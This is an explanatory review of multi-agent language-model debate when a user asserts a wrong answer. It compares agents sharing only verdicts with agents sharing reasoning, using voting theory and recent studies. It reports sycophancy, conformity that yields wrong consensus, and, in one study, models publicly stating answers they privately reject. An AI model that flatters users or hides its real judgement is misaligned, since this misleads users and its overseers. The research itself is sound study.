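# Sharing answers or sharing reasoning: how groups of language-model agents behave when the user is wrong

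## What agents can share, and how a group is scored

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting one answer from several language models. Each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers, and answers again, sometimes for several rounds. A majority vote on the last answers usually decides the result. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its usual form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, hoping that models would catch one another's mistakes. Researchers call each language model in the discussion an agent, and often all the agents are copies of the same model.

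In round 0, each agent answers the question without seeing its peers' answers. In each later round, every agent gets the question again, along with its peers' answers from the previous round. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) analyses a version that stops after a fixed number of rounds or as soon as all the agents agree. A group that agrees on a wrong answer in round 1 therefore has no later round in which to find the mistake.

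The user may also state their own answer when asking the question, and a wrong user is one whose stated answer is false. Every agent reads that answer in round 0, before seeing any peer's response, so a false claim can push all of the first answers the same way.

### One exchange, with and without reasons

Here is an invented case. A coat costs £100. The shop raises the price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. A user asks what the coat costs now and adds that they make it £100. The right answer is £96. Three agents judge the user's claim:

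| Agent | One-word verdict | Verdict with its reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | incorrect | incorrect: 20% of 120 is 24, so the price falls to 96 |
| B | correct | correct: up 20% and down 20% cancel out |
| C | correct | correct: the two changes are equal and opposite |

If the agents share only their verdicts, all A learns in round 1 is that both peers back the user. It may well switch, and then all three agree on £100. B and C learn that A disagrees, but not which price A calculated. If they also share their reasons, B and C can redo A's sum, which would move the group to £96. They may not redo it, though, and A could also be swayed by their reasons. "Up 20% and down 20% cancel out" reads like an explanation, so A could give way to it more readily than to a bare "correct".

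An independent vote counts the round-0 verdicts once. In the example, the result is wrong, two to one, whether or not the agents wrote down reasons. In answer polling, agents see one another's votes and then vote again, for one or more rounds. This uses an answer-only channel, in which agents see only their peers' final answers. In a reasoning channel, they also see the reasons for those answers.

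Counting independent votes works well. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on arithmetic problems. A single copy was right 81% of the time and a plain majority of the five 99%, because the wrong answers varied while the right one recurred. (Voting theory gives the exact conditions for this.) People worry about agents that share only answers because the agents are shown the votes and asked again. A later vote then partly repeats the earlier one, so five matching answers in round 3 can be much weaker evidence than in round 0. A wrong user also makes the independent vote less reliable, because errors with a shared cause are more likely to match.

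### What an agent receives and how it replies

Experiments in which agents share only their answers can differ in whether each agent has room to reason. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the answer-only condition, they showed each agent its own previous choice and those of its four anonymous peers, then asked it to reconsider and give its reasoning, its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The agents did not see each other's reasoning.

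*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) lets agents share much less. In its six-model experiment, the user is always wrong, and agents must reply with exactly one word, "correct" or "incorrect", on whether the user is right. In later rounds, each agent sees a list of named peers and their one-word verdicts, but not its own last verdict.

| Set-up | What arrives from peers | How the agent replies |
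|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | full responses, reasoning included | writes out a new solution |
| Hao and colleagues, no peers | nothing | reasoning, answer, confidence |
| Hao and colleagues, answer-only | answers | reasoning, answer, confidence |
| Hao and colleagues, reasoning | answers and reasoning | reasoning, answer, confidence |
| Kasprova and colleagues | one-word verdicts | one word |

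Du and colleagues found that their debates on school mathematics went better when agents also worked step by step. A group that must answer in single words may therefore do badly because its agents receive too little information from their peers, because they don't work through the problem before answering, or both. A fair test of what agents share keeps the form of the reply fixed and changes only what each agent receives from its peers, as Hao and colleagues did. None of the set-ups in the table has agents read their peers' reasons and then reply in one word, which would help to separate the benefit of reading an argument from the benefit of writing one.

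How much a peer learns from a bare answer also depends on the type of answer. A letter from a four-option question gives the peer a specific alternative to check. "Incorrect" rules out the user's option but leaves three others open, so the peer has less to check.

### Giving way to the user and giving way to peers

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user when the model would answer differently if nobody stated a view. To measure it, Kasprova and colleagues ask each four-option question twice, first neutrally and then with a user who endorses a wrong option. Among the questions where the model's neutral answer differed from the user's, they count how often the model switches to the user's answer. Conformity is switching to an answer because peers hold it.

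Deferring to the user and deferring to peers are distinct in theory but hard to tell apart in a discussion. Suppose an agent rejects the user's claim in round 0, sees four peers accept it, and accepts it in round 1. The user's statement is still in the prompt and the peers now repeat it, so either could have caused the switch. To find out which did, one would have to run the same discussion without the user's view, or with peers who oppose the user.

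Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two sources of conformity. Normative influence is yielding to meet other people's expectations, and informational influence is accepting what others say "as evidence about reality". The experimenters had 101 students match the lengths of lines while the other participants gave rigged answers. Over 36 judgements, students who faced the others in person made an average of 7.08 errors in the rigged direction. Students behind partitions, who saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel, still made 5.92. People judging alone, in the earlier study on which the experiment drew, made fewer than one. When they told students behind partitions that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, errors rose to 12.47. When students first wrote down their own judgement,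 errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37, although Deutsch and Gerard suspected that some students thought others could see the sheet. With an erasable pad, which removed that worry, students made 3.90 errors.

The lights on the panel showed only answers, yet they swayed people who had little social reason to yield. So answer-only exchange shouldn't be treated as pure social pressure, or reasoning as pure information. Hao and colleagues draw roughly that parallel, but it is loose because four peers who choose the same letter provide some evidence about the question, even if none of them explains why.

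In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) give "fitting in" a testable meaning for language models. They asked models to vote on which of two fruits to display in a room, assigned each model a private preference, and told it that its peers preferred the other fruit. Some ballots were named and others anonymous. A name adds no information about the fruit, so any extra yielding under a named ballot counts as normative conformity, or yielding to fit in. Four of six models yielded more when the vote carried their name. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluation or that the group would keep working together. Because the task has no right answer, the test isolates this effect but cannot show how much such yielding reduces accuracy.

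### Counting right answers and changes of answer

Individual accuracy is the share of all agents' answers that are right. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's majority answer is right, and it is the measure a user would care about. A change in individual accuracy does not always change the majority answer. If one agent in five is right and a second switches to the right answer, individual accuracy on that question rises by 20 points, but the majority answer is still wrong if the other three agree. If three are right and one switches to a wrong answer that the other two share, that single switch makes the majority answer wrong.

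A harmful flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a corrective flip is the reverse. Hao and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy but look like persuasion when all changed answers are counted together. Such changes cannot occur in the format Kasprova and colleagues use, because it has only two verdicts. The user is always wrong in that format, so every move towards the user's verdict is a harmful flip and every move away from it is a corrective one.

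Raw counts of flips mislead unless one knows where the group started. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before a round, *h* the share of those right answers that flip to wrong, and *c* the share of wrong answers that flip to right. Individual accuracy after the round is

*p*′ = *p* − *hp* + *c*(1 − *p*),

which exceeds *p* only when *c*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). At 50% accuracy a group gains whenever corrections are likelier than corruptions. At 80%, a wrong answer has to be more than four times as likely to flip as a right one, simply because there are four times as many right answers to lose. An exchange can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones without the agents behaving any differently.

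Wrong consensus is the case in which all agents agree on a wrong answer. A measure of agreement alone cannot tell it from success.

Models also change their answers when nobody argues with them. In a no-peer control, an agent answers again without seeing anything from a peer. In the main experiment of Hao and colleagues, 37% of answers changed under that control. They drew those answers from questions on which the five agents had disagreed, so the figure is surely higher than it would be over all questions, but it is still too large to ignore. They count a change as strict conformity only if the agent keeps its answer under the control and then moves to a peer's answer when it sees one.

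### Where debate came from, and why its gains came into doubt

A worked example from Du and colleagues shows the behavior they hoped for. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses that there are 225 gems in total, and the other correctly answers 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first adopts its count of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it says it agrees with the other agent and answers 595. The first revision looks like partial understanding, but the second could just as well be deference.

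Du and colleagues tested debate with three agents and two rounds, using the version of ChatGPT available in 2023. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8%, against 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one agent. On school mathematics, it scored 85.0% against 81.0% for the vote, a difference within the reported margins of error. They also reported cases in which every agent began wrong and the group still ended right, which a vote over the first answers cannot achieve. The agents were fairly "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

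Du and colleagues described debate as a combination of reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer, and the use of several agents. They tested each separately, but they did not test several agents that each reconsider alone and then vote. Debate also called the models more often than the vote did, so some of its gain might have come from asking them again.

Hao and colleagues ran the missing condition, in which agents reconsider their answers without seeing their peers' responses. Over 4,900 questions, their five agents had a majority accuracy of 76.22% in round 0. It rose to 77.35% both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read their peers' answers and reasoning. This is the right comparison for measuring the effect of sharing, but the study covered only one model, one round of exchange and multiple-choice questions without a wrong user.

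Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a vote of five Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 76.9%. Debate among five agents scored 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five rounds, which is below a single agent's 72%. The whole gap between the vote and two rounds of debate comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, debate did as well as the vote or slightly better. With Llama3.1-8B, the vote did better on five of the seven benchmarks. These results compare voting with exchange in general, so they don't separate the effect of sharing only answers from that of sharing reasoning.

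The evidence against debate is mixed. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate improves on the vote for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and that the gain lasts across rounds, but it finds hardly any gain for the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Theoretical results differ too. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one proof that debate beats the initial vote under certain conditions, and another that debate leaves expected correctness unchanged under a symmetry assumption.

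## What theory predicts when agents see only answers

The case for counting votes rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability, that probability is above one half, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With seven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If all seven instead go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time and the last six votes add nothing. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative and not measured.)

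When the user is wrong, the agents share a cause of error, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the user has asserted something false and plausible. Each agent's average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of seven is right about 80% of the time instead of 87%. Adding agents wouldn't help, because even a very large group would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every question with a false claim wrong, for an accuracy of about 80%.

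On the questions with a false claim, each of these agents is more likely to be wrong than right. Majority voting amplifies whichever answer the agents lean towards, so with seven votes an individual accuracy of 30% becomes a majority accuracy of about 13%.

With more than two options, Choi and colleagues prove that the most common vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the right answer is the one each agent is most likely to give, even if that likelihood is well under half. Their bound depends on the margin between the right answer and its closest rival, and it mostly covers large groups. With four options and a margin of 30 percentage points, it applies only to groups of at least 45 agents. They also give a bound for groups of any size whose members are right more than half the time. For the seven voters above, it guarantees a majority accuracy of only 43%,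 about half the true figure.

When a user names a wrong option, errors that would have been spread across several options concentrate on that one. This directly reduces the right answer's lead, so a right answer with 40% of the votes can lose to a wrong one with 45%. When agents may reply only "correct" or "incorrect", all errors fall on the same verdict even without the user's influence.

### What an endorsement is worth

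An agent can treat its peers' verdicts as evidence and use Bayes' rule to weigh them. Suppose agents endorse a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. An endorsement is then nine times as likely when the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. Three independent endorsements multiply them by 729. Now suppose that pressure from the user makes agents endorse false claims 40% of the time, while they still endorse true ones 90% of the time. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds by only 2.25, and three independent endorsements multiply them by about 11.

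The gap matters most when the claim was doubtful to begin with. If a claim has a one in ten chance of being true, a factor of 729 would make an agent about 99% sure of it, while a factor of 11 would make it 56% sure. An agent that ignores the user's influence on its peers would therefore be nearly certain of a claim that is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

Rejections keep more of their value. Under the same pressure, agents still reject 60% of false claims and only 10% of true ones, so a rejection divides the odds by 6, where it used to divide them by 9. One rejection now outweighs two endorsements:

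| Verdicts of three agents | Factor on the odds, no pressure | Factor on the odds, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| three endorse | 729 | 11.4 |
| two endorse, one rejects | 9 | 0.84 |
| one endorses, two reject | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| three reject | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The agents who judged the £100 coat split two to one for the user. With these numbers, that split is slight evidence that the user is wrong, but a majority vote would side with the user.

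An agent that sees only a peer's verdict of "correct" can't tell whether the peer redid the sum or took the user's word for it. It might know that users sway its peers in general, but not which endorsements the user influenced. Seeing the peers' reasons would sometimes reveal that influence, and three separate checks of the arithmetic are stronger evidence than three restatements of the user's argument. But reasons won't always reveal it, because a model can write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

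### Counting the same evidence again

If none of the agents has checked anything new, polling them again should not change the odds. An agent that mistakes three repeated endorsements for new evidence will square the factor of 11 and get about 130. Each further round multiplies the result by the same factor, so these agents grow more confident without any new evidence.

Economists call a related process an information cascade. In the textbook version, people choose one after another, and each has a private clue and can see the earlier choices. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, and the first two people follow their clues and agree. A third person whose clue points the other way does best to copy them, because two clues outweigh one. The third person makes the same choice whatever their clue, so the fourth learns nothing from it and faces the same situation, as does everyone after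 that. The first two people are both wrong 9% of the time, and then everyone who follows is wrong too, however long the line gets. *A normative theory of luck* describes the general danger that people set aside private beliefs because they think others know better, and that popular choices then reinforce themselves without reflecting what anyone privately believes.

Agents in a debate have an advantage over people who answer one after another: they answer simultaneously, so round 0 collects every agent's own verdict before any can copy. Copying begins in round 1 and lowers accuracy because the group takes its final vote from the last round and discards the first. Keeping the round-0 verdicts visible would let agents see which endorsements came before the exchange, but it would not remove the user's influence.

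### The balance of flips

Condorcet's theorem covers a single vote. Over repeated rounds, a group's final accuracy depends on the rate of corrective flips (wrong to right), *r*, and the rate of harmful flips (right to wrong), *h*. If *x* is the share of right answers, accuracy stops changing when the gains, (1 − *x*)*r*, equal the losses, *xh*, which happens at *x* = *r*/(*r* + *h*).

Suppose *x* = 0.8, *r* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.05. Wrong agents are twice as likely to change as right ones, but the first round corrects 2% of all answers and spoils 4%. Accuracy falls to 78% after one round, about 73% after five, and eventually towards 67%. With the same rates, a group that started at 50% would rise towards the same 67%, because long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If a wrong user swapped the rates, making *r* 0.05 and *h* 0.10, accuracy would settle at 33%. The matched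 experiments that add or remove peers' reasoning measure these rates for each channel.

Constant rates are a simplification, since an agent presumably gives way more readily when all its peers are wrong than when only one is. Suppose instead that a wrong agent's chance of flipping is proportional to the share of answers that are right, and a right agent's chance is proportional to the share that are wrong, so that *r* = *kx* and *h* = *k*(1 − *x*) for the same constant *k*. Gains and losses in accuracy are then both *kx*(1 − *x*), so on average accuracy stays where it started. If the two constants differ even slightly, accuracy drifts toward 100% or toward zero.

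### Debate as a martingale

Choi and colleagues derive the balanced case from a model of belief. In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Mathematicians call this scheme Pólya's urn, in which you draw a ball from an urn and put it back with another of the same colour.

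For example, five identical agents start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 70%. On average 3.5 of their five answers are right, and adding the answers to the weights gives an expected share of (7 + 3.5)/15, which is again 70%. Any single discussion will still shift the agents' beliefs. If all five are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 80%, and if only two are, it falls to 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. They conclude that debate on its own doesn't raise expected accuracy, and that nearly all of the improvement comes from the vote.

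The theorem concerns the individual agent. The group's majority can become less accurate after an exchange, because seeing the same five answers makes the agents' errors correlated, and voting helps most when errors are independent. In the same model, five agents that are each 70% likely to be right, and that give their own belief no more weight than one peer's answer, produce a correct majority 84% of the time in round 0. After one exchange, each agent is still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 78% of the time.

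The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. Identical agents meet that condition if they all see one another or if each sees only its own past answers. A line of three agents may not. If all start at 50% and only an end agent answers correctly, then in the model their beliefs after one exchange are 50%, 40% and 25%, starting from that agent. The middle agent sees all three, including itself, and their average belief is 38%, while its own is 40%. For a fully connected group of different models, Choi and colleagues suggest that the group's pooled belief is a martingale even where individual beliefs are not.

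They report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed essentially flat from round to round, as the model predicts. One result from the same experiments is hard to reconcile with this. On arithmetic, where the plain vote of five Qwen2.5-7B agents was almost always right, their majority was right only 76% of the time after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. If the majority is right on 67% of questions, at most about 80% of individual answers can be right, and that requires two of the five agents to be right on every question the majority gets wrong. This maximum is slightly below a single copy's accuracy of 81%, so individual accuracy on arithmetic probably fell, which means agents abandoned right answers more easily than the model allows.

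The urn model gives every answer the same weight, whatever supports it. The result follows from this assumption, but it means the model can't represent an agent that reads a peer's working on the £100 coat, redoes the sum and permanently changes its mind. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model to open-ended replies by measuring how similar they are in meaning. That wouldn't show whether the reasoning is valid, because three agents can agree closely on the same bad argument.

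They also broke the symmetry on purpose. In one variant, an agent that had once given the right answer kept it in all later rounds, which sets the harmful rate *h* to zero. After five rounds, accuracy on formal-logic questions was 68%, against 50% in ordinary debate. That rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, so they substituted the previous round's majority answer. Under one rule, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and under the other, they copied the majority answer 30% of the time. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy after five rounds was 75% and 76% with these rules. This recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary debate had lost relative to the plain vote, but did not beat the plain vote. When the user is wrong, the majority answer may be wrong too, and both rules would then help preserve it.

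### Answers that carry a probability

Agents that share only answers can still share more than a multiple-choice letter. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents arranged in a ring diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, both ranked lists of diseases with probabilities, and then ranked the diseases again.

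In classical models of opinion, people move towards a weighted average of the views around them, so nobody can end up more confident than the most confident person at the start. Pokharel and Dantu repeatedly found runs in which the probability agents assigned to the right disease rose above every agent's starting value. They explain this with a hidden "anchor", a fixed belief that the agent keeps moving towards whatever its neighbour answers.

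The evidence for anchors depends on the model. In tests that fitted the equations to some runs and predicted others, the anchor version accounted for 44% of the variation in how Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs changed, while averaging accounted for about 5%. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the anchor version's predictions were much worse than those from averaging. The samples are small, with three runs for each of ten diseases.

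These runs are evidence against averaging but not necessarily against the martingale. In the urn example, a belief can rise from 70% to 80% in one discussion, as long as falls in other discussions offset it. A rise also doesn't show that the agents learned from one another, because an agent might grow more confident just by answering again. A control in which agents answer again without seeing their peers' answers would distinguish these two explanations.

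### Misconceptions that many agents share

In Estornell and Liu's framework, a model reads the question and its peers' responses, infers an underlying idea (a "latent concept"), and writes a response that expresses it. They assume that, given the concept, the wording of the question and of the peers' responses has no further effect on what the model writes.

Bayes' rule then gives a formula much like the odds calculation for endorsements. The weight a model puts on an idea is the weight it would have had without peers, multiplied for each peer's response by the probability of that response if the idea were the true source. The effect of repeated responses therefore compounds. If a wrong response is twice as likely under a misconception as under the truth, ten copies of it multiply the odds in favour of the misconception by 1,024, even when all ten come from a single flaw in the training data.

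Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar responses grows, the model's next response comes to depend only on the idea behind them, and not on the other responses or the question. In a group of identical models, the chance that a further round changes the leading idea goes to zero as the group grows. They also prove that average accuracy after debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They say a model has a misconception when it treats a false idea as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the relevant questions. They expect adding agents to help little, because models train on much the same data.

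A wrong user can temporarily create a shared misconception. Agents that would have answered correctly on their own may all adopt the user's mistake for one question, and the formula then applies as it does to any other misconception.

The results on repetition and on identical models describe limits, and they don't show how large a group must be before the effect becomes serious. To test whether it occurs in groups of ordinary size, Estornell and Liu chose a target answer at random, had some of eleven agents give it and the rest give a different one, and showed all eleven responses to a model. The model was more likely to repeat the target when more of the responses gave it. Because the target was random, the experiment measures a majority's influence on the model but not the harm that influence does.

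In their actual debates, the gain over a single model shrank on three of four benchmarks as the first responses became more alike. Arithmetic was the exception, and they attributed this to a measure of text similarity that works badly on sums. Arithmetic debates were also far from static, with six copies of GPT-3.5 scoring 88% after ten rounds, compared with 53% for a single copy. A vote over the first answers might account for part of that gain, but they did not report the result of one.

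This framework accounts for arguments only through the probability of a response. In principle, a valid derivation could be so improbable under the misconception that it outweighs several bare assertions, but the framework doesn't describe how a model would recognise that the derivation is valid. The assumption about wording also excludes the most obvious use of a shared argument, in which an agent copies a peer's working line by line and finds the mistake. The theorems apply equally to agents that share answers and agents that share reasons, so they can't show which is safer.

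### Dissent that agents withhold

In the models so far, an agent's verdict comes directly from its belief. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private belief and a public statement, either of which may be right or wrong. Agents see only each other's statements. When most of an agent's peers contradict its belief, the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability *c*. It then comes to believe that answer with probability *a*. Agents that state their own belief may reconsider it when they see others disagree. The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often they change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

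Suppose almost everyone is wrong. The question is whether the few agents with the right belief will become more numerous or die out. In each round, their number is multiplied by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The term *ca* is the share of them who hide their belief and then lose it. The term (1 − *c*)γ is the net gain that comes from stating it. The minority grows only if *c* is below the critical rate

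*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, values that Mansuri and colleagues use in their diagram, the critical rate is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27% a round if agents withhold 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70% of the time.

Hiding a belief is harmless in the long run if the agent keeps it, since *c*\* rises to 1 as *a* falls to zero. Conformity also does little damage to a group that starts out mostly right, but it takes away the chance to recover from a wrong majority. A persuasive wrong user leaves the group with such a majority after round 0. The worst case is a choice between two options, as with one-word verdicts, because all the errors then fall on the same wrong answer.

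Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on a staged hiring decision. Five agents read a briefing with three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each agent also had private notes, and all the notes together favoured the stronger candidate. Only "informed" agents had enough notes to work this out alone, so the number of informed agents determined how many would start out right. In each of three rounds, the agents published a recommendation and could reveal one note. The researchers also asked each agent for its private answer in a separate query, promising that nobody would see the reply.

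The study tested each of nine models in three ways: with an instruction to answer honestly, with an instruction to value the group's cohesion, and with no extra instruction. Models told to value cohesion withheld more. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain over the round-0 vote shrank as the withholding rate rose above its critical level. The pattern held on two of three outside benchmarks and was unclear on the third, which requires combining facts from several documents.

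These results are correlations, so the study also set the withholding rate directly, with predictions recorded beforehand. Replacing every public answer with the visible majority's nearly eliminated the gain from discussion in all four models tested. Replacing every public answer with the agent's private one increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private. At least by this measure, agents built on some models sometimes state answers they do not hold, while those built on others hardly ever do.

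When models reasoned before they answered, their private answers moved to the majority along with their public ones, and they did not hide their dissent more. Switching reasoning off, or down to its minimum, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where Mansuri and colleagues compared the two settings. Reasoning here means an agent's own thinking, not the reasons it shows to peers.

The measured rates are imperfect estimates of the quantities in the model. A round counts as withholding whenever an agent publicly joins a majority it privately opposed in the previous round, even if new evidence persuaded it. In the reasoning models, both the evidence shown and the private answer favoured the majority in most of these rounds. Mansuri and colleagues also replayed the discussions with the dissent shuffled, and found that reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority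 of cases. They therefore treat γ as the observed flow of beliefs towards the right answer, not as the effect of hearing disagreement.

The equations include only the number of agents on each side, not their arguments or facts. The model predicted the outcome well when a group began with a correct majority, but because it leaves out facts, it underestimated how often groups that began wrong would recover. Those groups recovered when private notes reached the shared board. In the hiring task, agents have facts that their peers lack, so even a short disclosure can settle the matter. When a user makes a false claim about a sum or a point of general knowledge, every agent sees the same question and has no private facts to reveal, so recovery depends on whether an agent can show its peers why the claim is wrong.

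### Human groups that see answers and groups that argue

Experiments on people support some of this. When people learn others' estimates, they usually move towards the more common values, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that the group can then appear to agree on a value far from the truth. According to Mansuri and colleagues, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) found that groups converge on a shared answer without becoming more accurate. Individuals can still improve. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed a proportion over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a scale of 100. Anyone far from the truth may gain by moving towards the group's average, even if the average doesn't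 improve. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on who sees whose estimates.

The closest human parallel to the two channels comes from Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They gave large groups a reasoning problem whose right answer seems wrong at first. The right answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Arguments seem to matter more than the confidence of the person giving them. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and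 Mercier gave individuals arguments against their answers, and many switched to the right one. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion seems to work best when group members share an incentive but disagree about something. If a wrong user has led every agent to the same answer in round 0, the agents have no disagreement to discuss.

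## Experiments in which the user is wrong and agents exchange one-word verdicts

The most direct test of sharing answers against sharing reasoning would give many groups of agents the same false claim from a user. Some groups would share only their answers, some would share answers with reasons, and in the rest each agent would answer again without hearing from anyone. No published experiment appears to do this, so this report has to combine studies that each cover part of the comparison.

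*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of what agents share. It varies whether agents see their peers' answers, reasoning, both or neither, but it doesn't include a user who pushes a wrong answer. The closest study with such a user is by Kasprova and colleagues, who posted their paper in April 2026 and published it later that year at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research.

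Their groups consist of six open models: Llama 3B and 8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B from Alibaba. The numbers are billions of parameters, a rough measure of size. The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers chose elementary mathematics, machine learning, professional law and business ethics because models often gave in to the user on those subjects, and high-school biology because they rarely did. They used 250 questions to score the models beforehand and another 250 for the discussions.

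### One question, round by round

Suppose six agents consider the coat that costs £96, which the user says costs £100. In round 0, each agent reads a prompt in the user's voice that opens with "I am the user" and gives the question and the user's answer. The agent must judge whether that answer is factually correct and reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". These first verdicts are free of bias from peers but not from the user, whose answer each agent has already seen, though Kasprova and colleagues describe them as unbiased.

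In round 1, each agent reads the same prompt with added text. The researchers tell the agent that it will now see other agents' answers, that its goal is to find the factually correct answer, and that it may keep or change its answer. Five lines follow, each with a peer's name and verdict, such as "qwen14b: correct". The agent again replies with one word. Later rounds repeat this with the latest verdicts.

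The offer to keep an answer is odd, because agents never see their previous answers. Leaving out an agent's own verdict also distorts the count it sees. Suppose the six agents split three to three over the user's claim about the £100. Each agent, whichever side it took, sees two peers who agree with it and three who don't. If they all followed the majority they saw, they would swap sides and tie again. If four back the user and two don't, each of the four sees three peers on its side and two against, while each dissenter sees one on its side and four against. Following the majority would then produce a wrong consensus in one round.

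Showing agents their own verdicts would probably change the results, though the direction isn't obvious. Batra and colleagues found that the same text had a substantially different influence on an agent when they attributed it to that agent rather than to another.

Kasprova and colleagues don't explain how they score a three–three tie. They also describe the discussion in one place as a first round plus four more, and in another as round 0 followed by rounds 1 to 5, so it is unclear whether agents exchanged verdicts four or five times.

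### Three measures of sycophancy

Before the main discussions, the researchers scored each model alone by comparing its neutral answer to each question with its verdict on the user's answer. Let *N* be the number of questions, and let *K* be the set of questions on which the model's neutral answer differed from the user's. The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which the model endorses the user:

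AR = (number of questions with the verdict "correct") / *N*.

Stance-change sycophancy leaves out the questions on which the model would have chosen the user's answer anyway:

SCS = (number of questions in *K* with the verdict "correct") / |*K*|.

Confident sycophancy replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the probability that the model gives to "correct", when "correct" and "incorrect" are the only choices:

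CS = (1/|*K*|) × (sum of P("correct") over the questions in *K*).

Suppose a model's neutral answer matches the user's on 10 of 100 questions, and the model endorses the user's answer on 8 of those and on 18 of the other 90. Its agreement rate is 26% and its stance-change sycophancy is 20%. Confident sycophancy also measures leanings that don't show in the verdicts. If a model assigned "correct" a 45% probability on every question in *K* and always replied with the more probable word, its stance-change score would be zero and its confident score would be 45%.

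None of these formulas contains the right answer, which Kasprova and colleagues count as an advantage over scoring models by accuracy. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because agreement counts against a model only if the user is wrong, and whoever builds the test still has to know whether the user is wrong.

The last two measures also compare prompts that differ in more than the user's presence. As printed, the neutral prompt lists all four options, while the verdict prompt contains only the question and the user's answer. A model might choose the right option when the prompt lists it, yet accept a plausible wrong answer when the prompt doesn't. Asking whether £100 is the right answer, without attributing it to anybody, could separate this effect from deference, but Kasprova and colleagues didn't run that version.

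When answering alone, most of the models resisted the user fairly well, and stance-change sycophancy was zero for most combinations of model and subject. Qwen 14B was the most sycophantic, endorsing the user's wrong answer on 43% of elementary mathematics questions and 50% of machine learning questions. Qwen 32B stayed near zero in almost every subject. These two models are the largest tested but fall at opposite ends of the range, so the results are weak evidence for a trend with size.

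### How far accuracy fell

When agents exchanged verdicts and knew nothing about one another's sycophancy, accuracy fell over the rounds. Kasprova and colleagues plot this fall without stating its size in the text, but their other results suggest a rough upper limit. In a second condition, agents also saw labels ranking their peers by sycophancy. Round 0 uses the same prompt in both conditions, so the groups should start equally accurate. Individual models' accuracy then fell without the labels and rose with them, and the majority's final accuracy was 10.5 points higher with the best labels than without any. If the majority's accuracy moved in the same direction as the individual models', the 10.5 points are the sum of the fall and the rise, so the majority's accuracy fell by less than 10.5 points without labels.

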